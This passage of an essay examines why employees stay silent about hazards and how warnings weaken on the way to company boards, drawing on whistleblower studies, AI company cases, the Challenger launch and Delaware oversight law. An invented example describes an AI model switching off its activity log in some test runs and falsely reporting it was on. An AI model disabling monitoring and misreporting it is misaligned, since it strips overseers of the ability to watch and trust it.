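Employees may also misjudge the danger of speaking up. Burris (2022) describes research as divided on how managers treat people who do. Some studies find that supervisors rate them more highly, while other scholars argue that managers retaliate by damaging their performance ratings and careers. If employees overestimate the danger, a company could correct them by publicising what happened to people who raised concerns. If they are right, it would first have to change how its managers behave.

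### Motives that the model leaves out

For many people, fear affects the decision to speak up, so it is not the calm calculation described in the model. Milliken and her co-authors point out that frightened people more easily remember events that confirm their fear, and so may exaggerate the danger. One interviewee had watched colleagues suffer verbal abuse for raising broken promises, and doubted that she was strong enough to face the same. She may have judged the risk accurately, but she did not describe her decision in terms of probabilities.

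Duty can lead people to speak up even when they expect to lose more than they gain. A safety researcher might report a hazard that management will almost certainly ignore, because keeping quiet would make the researcher partly responsible. It is more useful to keep duty separate from the expected gains and ask how strong it would have to be to outweigh the expected loss. If a clear conscience counted as a gain, the model would fit any decision and could no longer predict what people will do.

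Loyalty can lead employees to speak up or to stay silent. Several of Milliken's interviewees kept quiet to protect someone they liked, such as a boss whom a complaint would put in a bad position or a predecessor close to retirement. Loyalty to a company's mission could make an employee report a hazard, or keep quiet about one that might embarrass the company in front of regulators and competitors. Identity can also have either effect. An employee who thinks of himself as a careful scientist may be proud to raise a doubt that a colleague who wants above all to be a team player may be ashamed to raise.

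Of the factors left out, colleagues' example is probably the most important for an organisation. Of the 34 interviewees who had felt unable to speak, 26 thought that others knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable about raising it. Some had learned to stay silent from their own bad experiences, and others from seeing what happened to someone else. Employees' choices therefore affect one another. A manager may hear nothing from ten engineers who share a concern if each waits for another to go first. If all ten sign the same memo, the concern is harder to ignore and any one of them is harder to punish.

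### What whistleblower cases can add

Whistleblowing means that an insider tells someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation, about wrongdoing or serious danger. It is rarer and more drastic than telling a manager about a problem, but public records often contain enough detail to reconstruct why a person did it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

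Beri and Baker give many results as ranges because the records have gaps. The lower figure counts only cases where a factor was clearly present, and the upper figure adds the unclear cases.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | at least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | at least 33% |
| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Deterred by possible social costs | 47–77% |
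| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

Doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation, which fits the model's emphasis on both. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Some companies therefore had a chance to deal with the problem before outsiders learned of it.

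The sample contains only people who spoke up, most of whom became well known for it, so it can't show what separated them from colleagues who kept quiet. Perhaps 87% of the silent colleagues also had moral objections, and something else made the difference. Fear may have been more common among the silent colleagues and kept them from speaking. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who chose not to report and used it when judging motives, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish as data.

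Sampling notable whistleblowers probably distorts some figures more than others. People who stay anonymous seldom become notable, so the 13% who sought anonymity is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. The findings about moral motives are somewhat better supported, because an earlier study of drug industry whistleblowers also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives, even though its subjects stood to receive large rewards. However, whistleblowers and journalists both prefer to report noble motives, and Beri and Baker could reduce that bias only by comparing different accounts.

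### Money, leaks and uncertain risks at AI companies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and has collected 22 cases from AI and technology companies, reports that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. Its source for that figure is a forum post.

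Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to AIWI, he risked losing about $2 million in equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal helped bring the agreements to public attention. OpenAI stopped tying vested equity to the agreements that May after press reports, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Employees who had to decide before then could not count on keeping theirs. They risked losing more than most people's life savings, while the benefit of being free to criticise OpenAI was uncertain and would go mostly to others.

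The agreements applied to people who had left, so they did not directly stop current employees from warning a manager or the board. Employees could still learn something from them about how the company treated criticism. The agreements also mattered to employees who saw resignation as a last resort, because anyone who resigned in protest and signed could no longer publicly explain why.

Another deterrent is the chance that the company will identify an anonymous source. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and find out which employees had seen the leaked information. The reported purpose was to trace disclosures to the press, and a company whose research is worth billions has good reasons to look for leaks.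 But an employee who knows such a tool exists may also doubt that an anonymous internal report would stay anonymous. AIWI relied on public sources for its cases and did not ask the companies to comment.

The hazard itself may also be harder to report than fraud, because it may break no law. Insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. An employee who objects to a shorter test has to argue that management is making a bad decision, and cannot simply point to a rule that it breaks. The same difficulty arises when a company has formally approved the conduct. AIWI describes an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, and that the company's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved. Anyone who wanted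 to challenge it internally would have had to persuade people who had already agreed to it. (Legal protection for people who report dangers of this kind is a separate question, and the law has started to change.)

Scientific disagreement makes it even harder to decide whether to speak up. Worried researchers have their own doubts, and their colleagues may think a model's odd behaviour is just a bug, which makes it less likely that anyone will heed the warning.

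Some employees may stay silent to protect their influence. A safety researcher could expect an objection to the current launch to fail, and decide to save their credibility for a more dangerous model. Fear of losing credibility is reasonable, since people who get a reputation as complainers do lose influence, according to Milliken's account of labels. But the same reasoning will apply at the next launch, so the researcher may never object. It is not known how many people at AI companies reason this way.

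The most direct evidence of how AI company employees think about speaking up comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative's interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found even asking about the procedures uncomfortable. Another expected a formal report to lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, much like the business students who feared a bad label more than punishment.

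This evidence is thin because the group published the remarks as part of a campaign to make AI companies disclose their whistleblowing policies, and did not state how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to such a group. The group also had a fairly good impression of the system at one or more of the companies. The interviews make it likely that some insiders distrust internal channels, but they don't show what share do or whether the distrust has kept any particular warning from a board.

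Research on software engineers in general has reached similar conclusions. *It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) reports ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Personal insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even those in relatively strong positions often lacked the power to resolve a concern. Most of them did not work at frontier AI developers, so the study is weaker evidence about silence at those companies than about engineers' limited power to fix the problems they recognise.

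### The case that AI researchers speak more freely

There is good reason to expect less silence at AI companies than in a factory or an investment bank, because AI researchers are in great demand. Beri and Baker cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A person who can find another well-paid job within weeks has less to fear from dismissal. If the loss in the model falls from 400 to 100, the expected loss drops from 20 to 5, and even a 10% chance of being heeded makes speaking worthwhile.

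Many insiders have spoken up. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people raised concerns anonymously through journalists, and the dismissals and open letters of 2026 added criticism under people's own names. Of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection, three later founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and another still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, fared worse, remaining unemployed despite winning two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation.

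Beri and Baker argue, to the contrary, that high pay gives AI employees more to lose. They also note that the AI industry is small and close-knit, which raises the social risk of whistleblowing. Both views can be right about different people. A famous researcher can probably withstand a quarrel with an employer, but a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job, or a contractor who labels data, has much less protection. In-demand skills also won't help people much if other developers avoid hiring known critics.

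The public record does not show how many employees had similar concerns and kept them to themselves. It mostly covers what people told journalists and the public, often after they had left or after the decision they objected to. A company can have many outspoken former employees and still have a board that hears about hazards too late. AIWI found that all six of its named whistleblowers had tried internal channels first, but its collection, like Beri and Baker's sample, would not include people who never spoke up.

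Being outspoken in general may not make someone more likely to warn of danger. Researchers distinguish promotive voice, or suggesting improvements, from prohibitive voice, or warning of harm. *The Dispositional Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* used survey data from 291 employees and their managers. Employees with a strong approach orientation, roughly those drawn to possible gains, made more suggestions but gave fewer warnings. Employees more concerned with avoiding bad outcomes gave more warnings. If AI companies hire mainly people who are excited by what they could build, those employees may argue frankly about how to improve a model but say much less about why it might be dangerous.

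## How warnings change on the way to the board

When an employee raises a concern, a manager decides whether to pass it on and how to word it. The next manager up makes the same decision about the first manager's version. Upward filtering is the loss, delay or softening of bad news as it passes up through managers. It can happen without anyone lying, and some of it is necessary because no board could read every concern in a company.

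The best-documented case comes from NASA. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the rocket motors, had warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the officials who gave the final approval did not know about this warning.

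Every launch went through four levels of review. Thiokol certified its motors in writing at Level IV, and project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, was at Level I. Moore's position most resembled that of an AI company's board, since he made the final decision and depended on what people at the lower levels told him.

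### How warnings get weaker

People pass on bad news less readily than good news. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser's phrase "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the two designed a 1970 experiment to test whether the badness of the news was enough to cause the effect, excluding other explanations such as how the recipient had treated the messenger before or an obvious punishment for delivering the message. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) calls the effect robust but asks whether it might come from eagerness to share good news, though a board would get too favorable a picture either way.

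People are reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. In a later experiment with 309 participants, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, people's reluctance was more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient than with a concern for appearances. If managers are similar, protecting them from retaliation will only partly solve the problem, because some will still soften a warning to avoid distressing a boss who has promised a launch date. The experiments can't show how strong this reluctance is inside a company.

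Summarising weakens warnings too. Managers who shorten a report can easily cut doubts, because doubts take space to explain and rarely point to a clear next step. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on damage to the O-rings. One draft conclusion was that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Marshall apparently told Thiokol to delete it, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center. Marshall's managers did not believe that temperature mattered, since rings had eroded in both cool and warm weather. The briefing was thorough, but it left out the effect of low temperatures, which would matter most in the Challenger accident five months later.

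The person who decides whether to forward a warning often also answers for the schedule it threatens. Thiokol's contract offered fees of up to 14% of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record. Thiokol would have lost a lot of money if a mission failed, but damaged O-rings cost it nothing. The company put five full-time engineers, out of 2,500, on a task force to fix the seals. To get extra money from NASA for this, it would have had to admit that its design had failed. In October 1985, the head of the task force wrote a memo that included the word "HELP!", but no Marshall official saw it or similar memos.

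The last mechanism works before anyone decides what to forward. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from expected performance as normal. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the engineers who saw erosion were not more alarmed. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage was so unusual that it seemed unlikely to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed to confirm the machine was behaving as predicted.

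In December 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster rockets at Marshall, reported "No 61–B Flight Anomalies" to headquarters, although the flight's O-rings had eroded. He later explained that erosion was expected and so no longer counted as an anomaly. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to a similar argument, that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He replied that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam of a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack.

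### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers first raised their concern with Marshall in a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

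In a second conference that evening, the engineers explained that cold made the rings stiff and slow to seal. After the flight at 53°F, they had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by this but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Marshall's managers also made the serious technical objection that gas had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the cold, admitted he had no data to quantify his concern.

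Thiokol then left the call for half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company rejoined the call and recommended launching. When Reinartz asked for other views, nobody objected.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motors were ready to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". When the data are inconclusive, requiring proof of safety leads to a delay, while requiring proof of danger leads to a launch. Mulloy denied that Marshall had reversed the burden of proof, and another Thiokol employee thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review. But the boosters would be colder than the 40°F limit for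 which they were certified, so it is hard to see how the launch could have passed a test requiring proof of safety.

The warning then grew weaker at each level:

| Who | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Reinartz and Mulloy (Level III) | Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and its managers had reversed this |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold and first advised against launching, but the matter was resolved |
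| Aldrich (Level II) | Ice on the launch pad and rough seas for the ships that recovered the boosters; nothing about the O-rings |
| Moore (Level I) | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, also told his boss that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not pass this on to Hardy, and Powers did not raise it with anyone more senior. Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have opposed the launch had they known more. They said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done that morning.

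### Two estimates of failure

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the shuttle was to fail. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100 per flight, while management's figure was 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle within 25 flights was about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵) by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by management's. The accident alone is strong evidence against management's figure.

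The engineers did not all agree, however. For failure of the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000 and engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. The Marshall engineers' managers claimed 1 in 100,000. Feynman did not know whether managers believed their number or were exaggerating to secure government funding. If they believed it, he thought, they had hardly been communicating with their own engineers.

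He found much better practice in the shuttle's software. An independent group tested each new version as if it were a customer and took an adversarial attitude to the programmers. It took every error it found seriously and traced the cause. Standards for the software had not slipped as they had for the rockets, although both were under the same agency and launch schedule. Hierarchy and deadlines evidently do not inevitably lead people to filter warnings or lower standards.

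### Objections to the story of suppressed engineers

The commission blamed managers at Marshall for keeping problems to themselves, which *The Challenger Accident* considers an oversimplification. It says the managers had studied the joints for years, concluded that the joints were safe and told their superiors so. On this account, they failed to mention contrary evidence because they were confident, not because they were hiding a danger they recognised. The chapter relies partly on testimony from managers who had reason to defend themselves, but the August 1985 briefing supports it. The commission itself found the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Part of the warning therefore reached headquarters, which let the flights continue.

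Vaughan also rejects the idea that individuals hid bad news. She argues that NASA suffered from "structural secrecy", meaning officials knew about a problem but had to rely on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. Each review passed the project's conclusions up to the next, so an early mistake carried more authority at each level. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book on the launch, she found that no rules were broken. That finding is open to dispute, because Aldrich testified that NASA's requirements clearly called for critical problems to come to him and then to Moore.

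Others have blamed the engineers' presentation. Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, argued that a single chart of temperature against O-ring damage would have stopped the launch. Past flights did show a pattern, with joint trouble on all four flights below 66°F but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers had asked for the launch temperatures of past flights and had not received them. They add that Tufte's chart tracks the wrong kind of damage and mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but if the engineers did lack the data, knowing how to chart it better would not have helped them.

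These criticisms matter for an AI company because a manager's confidence can stop a warning as effectively as fear can. Protecting dissenters would not have made Mulloy think the erosion was worth reporting. After the Challenger accident, NASA opened the whole review process to engineers, who had previously attended only the lower levels. It still lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of insulating foam in 2003, after years in which falling foam had come to seem normal. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, attributes both losses to the same features of the organisation.

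### The arithmetic of layers

The reporting rate is the probability that a hazard noticed by an employee is reported to the governance body in recognisable form. With three managers between the employee and the board, it is

R = v × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Here v is the chance that the employee speaks up, and each f is the chance that a manager who receives the warning forwards it in recognisable form. With invented figures, and the same f for all three managers:

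| Employee speaks up | Each manager forwards | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

If only one of the two factors improves, the reporting rate stays below half. Safety climate affects both, because a manager deciding whether to forward a warning weighs much the same chances as the employee who raised it. A better climate could therefore move a company from the first row to the last and triple its reporting rate.

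An average can hide one manager who passes on few warnings. If the employee speaks up with probability 0.9 and two managers each forward warnings with probability 0.95, but a third forwards them with probability only 0.3, the reporting rate is about 0.24, slightly worse than in the first row. Since climate differs a lot between groups within a company, a board should worry most about the manager through whom all the warnings pass.

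A second route to the board helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent routes that each deliver 26% of warnings would together deliver about 45%. At NASA, the same mistaken belief blocked both routes to Aldrich. The log of flight anomalies was also meant to inform him, but it contained no reports of O-ring erosion because the managers who filled it in no longer considered erosion an anomaly.

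### Selection and distortion

Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections because they were a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. He added that his project dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. This is a reasonable principle, because if every Level III problem had gone to Moore, he could not have told which ones mattered.

Suppose an AI company's employees raise 200 worries in a year, and ten of them concern serious hazards. Again with three managers and invented figures:

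| Each manager forwards | Serious hazards that reach the board | False alarms that reach the board |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 190 |
| 90% of serious hazards, 50% of false alarms | 7 | 24 |
| 80% of serious hazards, 20% of false alarms | 5 | 2 |

The strictest managers send the board the fewest false alarms, but their reports omit half of the serious hazards. A board that almost never gets a false alarm should therefore suspect that it is missing real hazards. How many false alarms it should accept depends on how bad they are compared with missed hazards. If missing a serious hazard is 100 times as bad as examining a false alarm, any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being right is worth forwarding. This comparison should include more than the time spent on false alarms, because directors who hear too many may stop paying attention.

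Selection is useful when it removes details that would not change the directors' decision and keeps the rest as serious and uncertain as the original. It distorts a warning when the directors would decide differently if they read the original. Mulloy's defence fails by this standard. In 1983 NASA had cut back the reports that Level II required, but it still required them for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, including the booster joints. Moore could also have learned in one sentence that a contractor's engineers had advised against the launch and that its managers had overruled them within hours.

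Fixed rules about what to report help with familiar hazards but can fail with new ones. On the morning of the Challenger launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on the surface of the right-hand booster, which later failed. The crew did not report the reading because no launch criterion covered surface temperature. An AI company's safety framework can list only the dangers its writers foresaw, so someone must also be free to pass on warnings about other dangers.

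### From a researcher's note to a board slide

In this invented example, an AI company plans to release a model that carries out computer tasks on its own, and a researcher tests whether the model leaves its monitoring switched on.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Researcher's note | "In 6 of 200 runs the model switched off its activity log. In 2 of these it then told us the log was on. I can't explain this, and we only tested short tasks. We shouldn't release until we have tested long ones." |
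| Team lead's summary | "Model disabled logging in 3% of runs. Cause under investigation. Longer tests recommended." |
| Launch manager's report | "Logging worked in 97% of runs, similar to the previous model. Longer tests planned after launch." |
| Board slide | "Monitoring: no launch-blocking issues." |

The team lead left out the two false statements because two cases seemed too few to mention. She also knew that the launch manager had promised a date, so she changed the advice against the release into a recommendation for more tests. The launch manager, who was responsible for meeting that date, compared the new model's 3% with the previous model's rate, which had switched off its log in 2% of runs. The company had accepted that rate, so 3% looked normal. Whoever made the slide had 30 topics to cover and needed to know only whether anything blocked the launch.

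Everyone who passed the warning on could defend what they wrote, yet the directors learn nothing about the problem. With only 200 runs, the true rate at which the model switches off its log could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. At a rate of 3%, if customers gave the model 100,000 such tasks a day, it would switch off its log 3,000 times a day. Nobody knows whether it does so more often on long tasks, which are what customers will use it for.

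The slide had room for the lost details. In under 40 words, it could have read: "The model switched off its activity log in 6 of 200 short tests and misreported this twice. Cause unknown; long tasks untested. The researcher recommends delay. The launch manager disagrees, because the previous model did much the same." The directors might still have approved the release, perhaps rightly, but they would have known they were rejecting the researcher's advice.

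## What a board can conclude when it hears nothing

The "no launch-blocking issues" slide in that example would have looked the same if the researcher had found nothing wrong. When directors hear of no hazard, either there is none or the warning did not reach them. How much they can conclude from silence depends on the reporting rate.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose directors initially see a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hazard that someone at the company has noticed. Suppose also that there are no false alarms, so a report settles the question. If no report arrives, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability of a hazard, where R is the reporting rate:

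P(hazard | silence) = 0.2 × (1 − R) / [0.2 × (1 − R) + 0.8]

If 20 of 100 releases have such a hazard and the reporting rate is 0.26, the board hears of roughly 5 of the 20 and nothing about the other 15. It also hears nothing about the 80 safe releases, so 15 of the 95 releases with no report, or about 16%, are dangerous.

| Reporting rate | Hazards reported, of 20 | Hazards hidden | Chance of a hazard after silence |
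|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.26 | 5 | 15 | 16% |
| 0.77 | 15 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The two middle rates come from the earlier calculation about layers, in which a better safety climate could raise the rate from 0.26 to 0.77. At 0.26, the directors learn almost nothing from silence. If they wrongly believe their company's rate is 0.77, they will underestimate the danger by a factor of three, and they won't be able to see the mistake, because a slide reporting no problems looks the same at either rate.

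False alarms would make silence even slightly weaker evidence of safety. If one safe release in ten also prompted a warning, then at a rate of 0.26, silence would leave a 17% chance of a hazard. The calculation also leaves out hazards that nobody has noticed, and silence is no evidence about those.

### Why many witnesses may not help

A director could object that a serious hazard at an AI company would have several witnesses, and that surely one of them would get through. If five employees notice the same hazard and each independently has a reporting rate of 0.26 (0.256 before rounding), the chance of at least one report is

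1 − 0.744⁵ ≈ 0.77

But employees of one company are not independent. They work under the same executives, they have seen the same colleagues rewarded or pushed out, and some of them wait for others to go first. Suppose that half the time the climate silences everyone, and that otherwise each employee has a reporting rate of 0.51. The average rate is the same as before, but the chance of at least one report falls to

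0.5 × (1 − 0.49⁵) ≈ 0.49

Adding witnesses hardly helps when they share a safety climate. With 50 independent witnesses a report would be practically certain, but with a shared climate the chance of a report can never exceed 50%. If the board hears nothing from five independent witnesses, the probability of a hazard drops from 20% to about 5%. If the witnesses share a climate, it drops only to about 11%, and it stays there however many witnesses there are.

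A long silence can even be a bad sign. Suppose a company's safety climate stays the same from release to release, and its directors at first think it equally likely to be good or silencing. They then hear of no hazard in ten releases in a row. This would always happen in a silencing climate but only about 12% of the time in a good one, because on average two of the ten releases would have a hazard and someone would almost certainly report each one. The directors should now be about 90% sure that the climate is silencing, and silence about the eleventh release should lower their estimate of the chance that it has a hazard only from 20% to 18%.

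This result depends on the claim that a fifth of releases have a serious hazard. If such hazards are much rarer, we should expect ten releases without a report from a healthy company. Directors can't tell from the board's records whether the company is safe or its employees are afraid to report hazards, so they need some measure of the reporting rate that doesn't depend on the reports themselves.

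### Decisions made on the wrong picture

A board that misreads silence will approve some releases that it would otherwise have delayed. It may also attach the wrong conditions to a release, such as stricter limits on a danger that testers examined thoroughly and none on one they had no time to test.

Directors also divide money, staff and computing power among the hazards they know about, so an unreported hazard gets no safeguard. If the missing safeguard is a monitoring system, the company will find it harder to notice the next hazard, and the board will hear even less.

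Directors may also give regulators assurances that they believe but their staff know are false. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In January 2021, Boeing admitted to US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software, so US airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud. Boeing's directors, and everyone else above the pilots who relied on the FAA's approval, were relying on an incomplete account from their own company.

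The risk is similar for AI developers, who now make formal statements about safety. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It is uncertain how a court would treat an assurance that the directors sincerely believed but several engineers knew to be wrong. Those engineers may assume that the board already knows, and see little point in reporting the problem.

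### The duty of oversight

Directors who fail to learn about a danger can also face a lawsuit. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. Stockholders enforce it through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company.

The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its staff broke rules on payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has an adequate system for getting information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it:

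- Directors utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag.

The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains why *Stone* matters to directors personally. Delaware companies' charters routinely protect directors from having to pay damages for carelessness, but *Stone* placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, which that protection does not cover.

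For two decades after *Caremark*, stockholders seldom got far with such claims. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, management had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak. The board's minutes for that year mentioned none of them.

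Blue Bell's directors argued that they did not need their own monitoring system because federal and state regulators already inspected the factories. The court rejected this argument. It found that nominal compliance with regulations did not imply that the board itself monitored food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). By the same reasoning, an AI company that publishes a framework and files the required reports has not shown that its directors follow what happens under it. The duty also applies to private companies, since Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes.

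### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, allowed stockholders' oversight claim against Boeing's directors to proceed.

Her opinion described a board with almost no means of learning about safety problems. None of its committees was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required management to tell it about safety problems. Management reported when it chose to, and mostly passed on favourable news. Some managers had seen warning signs, but these never reached the directors.

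Zurn held that the stockholders had a viable claim under both parts of *Stone*. The board had set up no real system for monitoring safety before the first crash. Afterwards, on the stockholders' account, it treated that crash as a public relations problem and did not investigate whether the plane was safe. The ruling did not establish that the directors were liable, because at that stage a judge assumes the stockholders' factual allegations are true.

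The case settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, which Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the stockholders, calls the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and up to $29.7 million of that was to go to the stockholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management, an insurance publication.

According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, permanently separate the roles of chief executive and board chair, and provide an ombudsperson to whom employees could take safety concerns for at least five years. The ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, so a concern could still stop with an executive before reaching the board.

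### How hard these claims are to win

In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Boeing's board now had an Aerospace Safety Committee, and she found that it had "received copious reporting", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026). The stockholders had devoted 95 pages of their complaint to routine reports and presentations, and they claimed that the risks in them were red flags the directors had ignored. Zurn replied that this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) points out that some of the supposed red flags had nothing to do with the panel, and that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

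The two Boeing rulings give directors a strong reason to set up a committee and ask for reports, but much less reason to find out whether employees tell the truth in those reports. A court examines whether directors made a good-faith effort, and a board can pass that test with a reporting rate of 0.26. In the second case, the panel came off even though Boeing's directors had plenty of information about safety.

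The standard is deliberately hard to meet. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* explains that even gross negligence is not enough, because directors must have known that they were failing in their duty. Stockholders must also produce specific facts before they can question witnesses. They usually get these facts by demanding company records, and K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) stresses the importance of this step. A board's silence can also be evidence in court. At Blue Bell, a year of minutes that never mentioned listeria counted against the directors.

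Trials are extremely rare. A claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first against a public company director ever to do so, according to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The stockholders sought $8 billion, and the two sides settled on the second day of trial.

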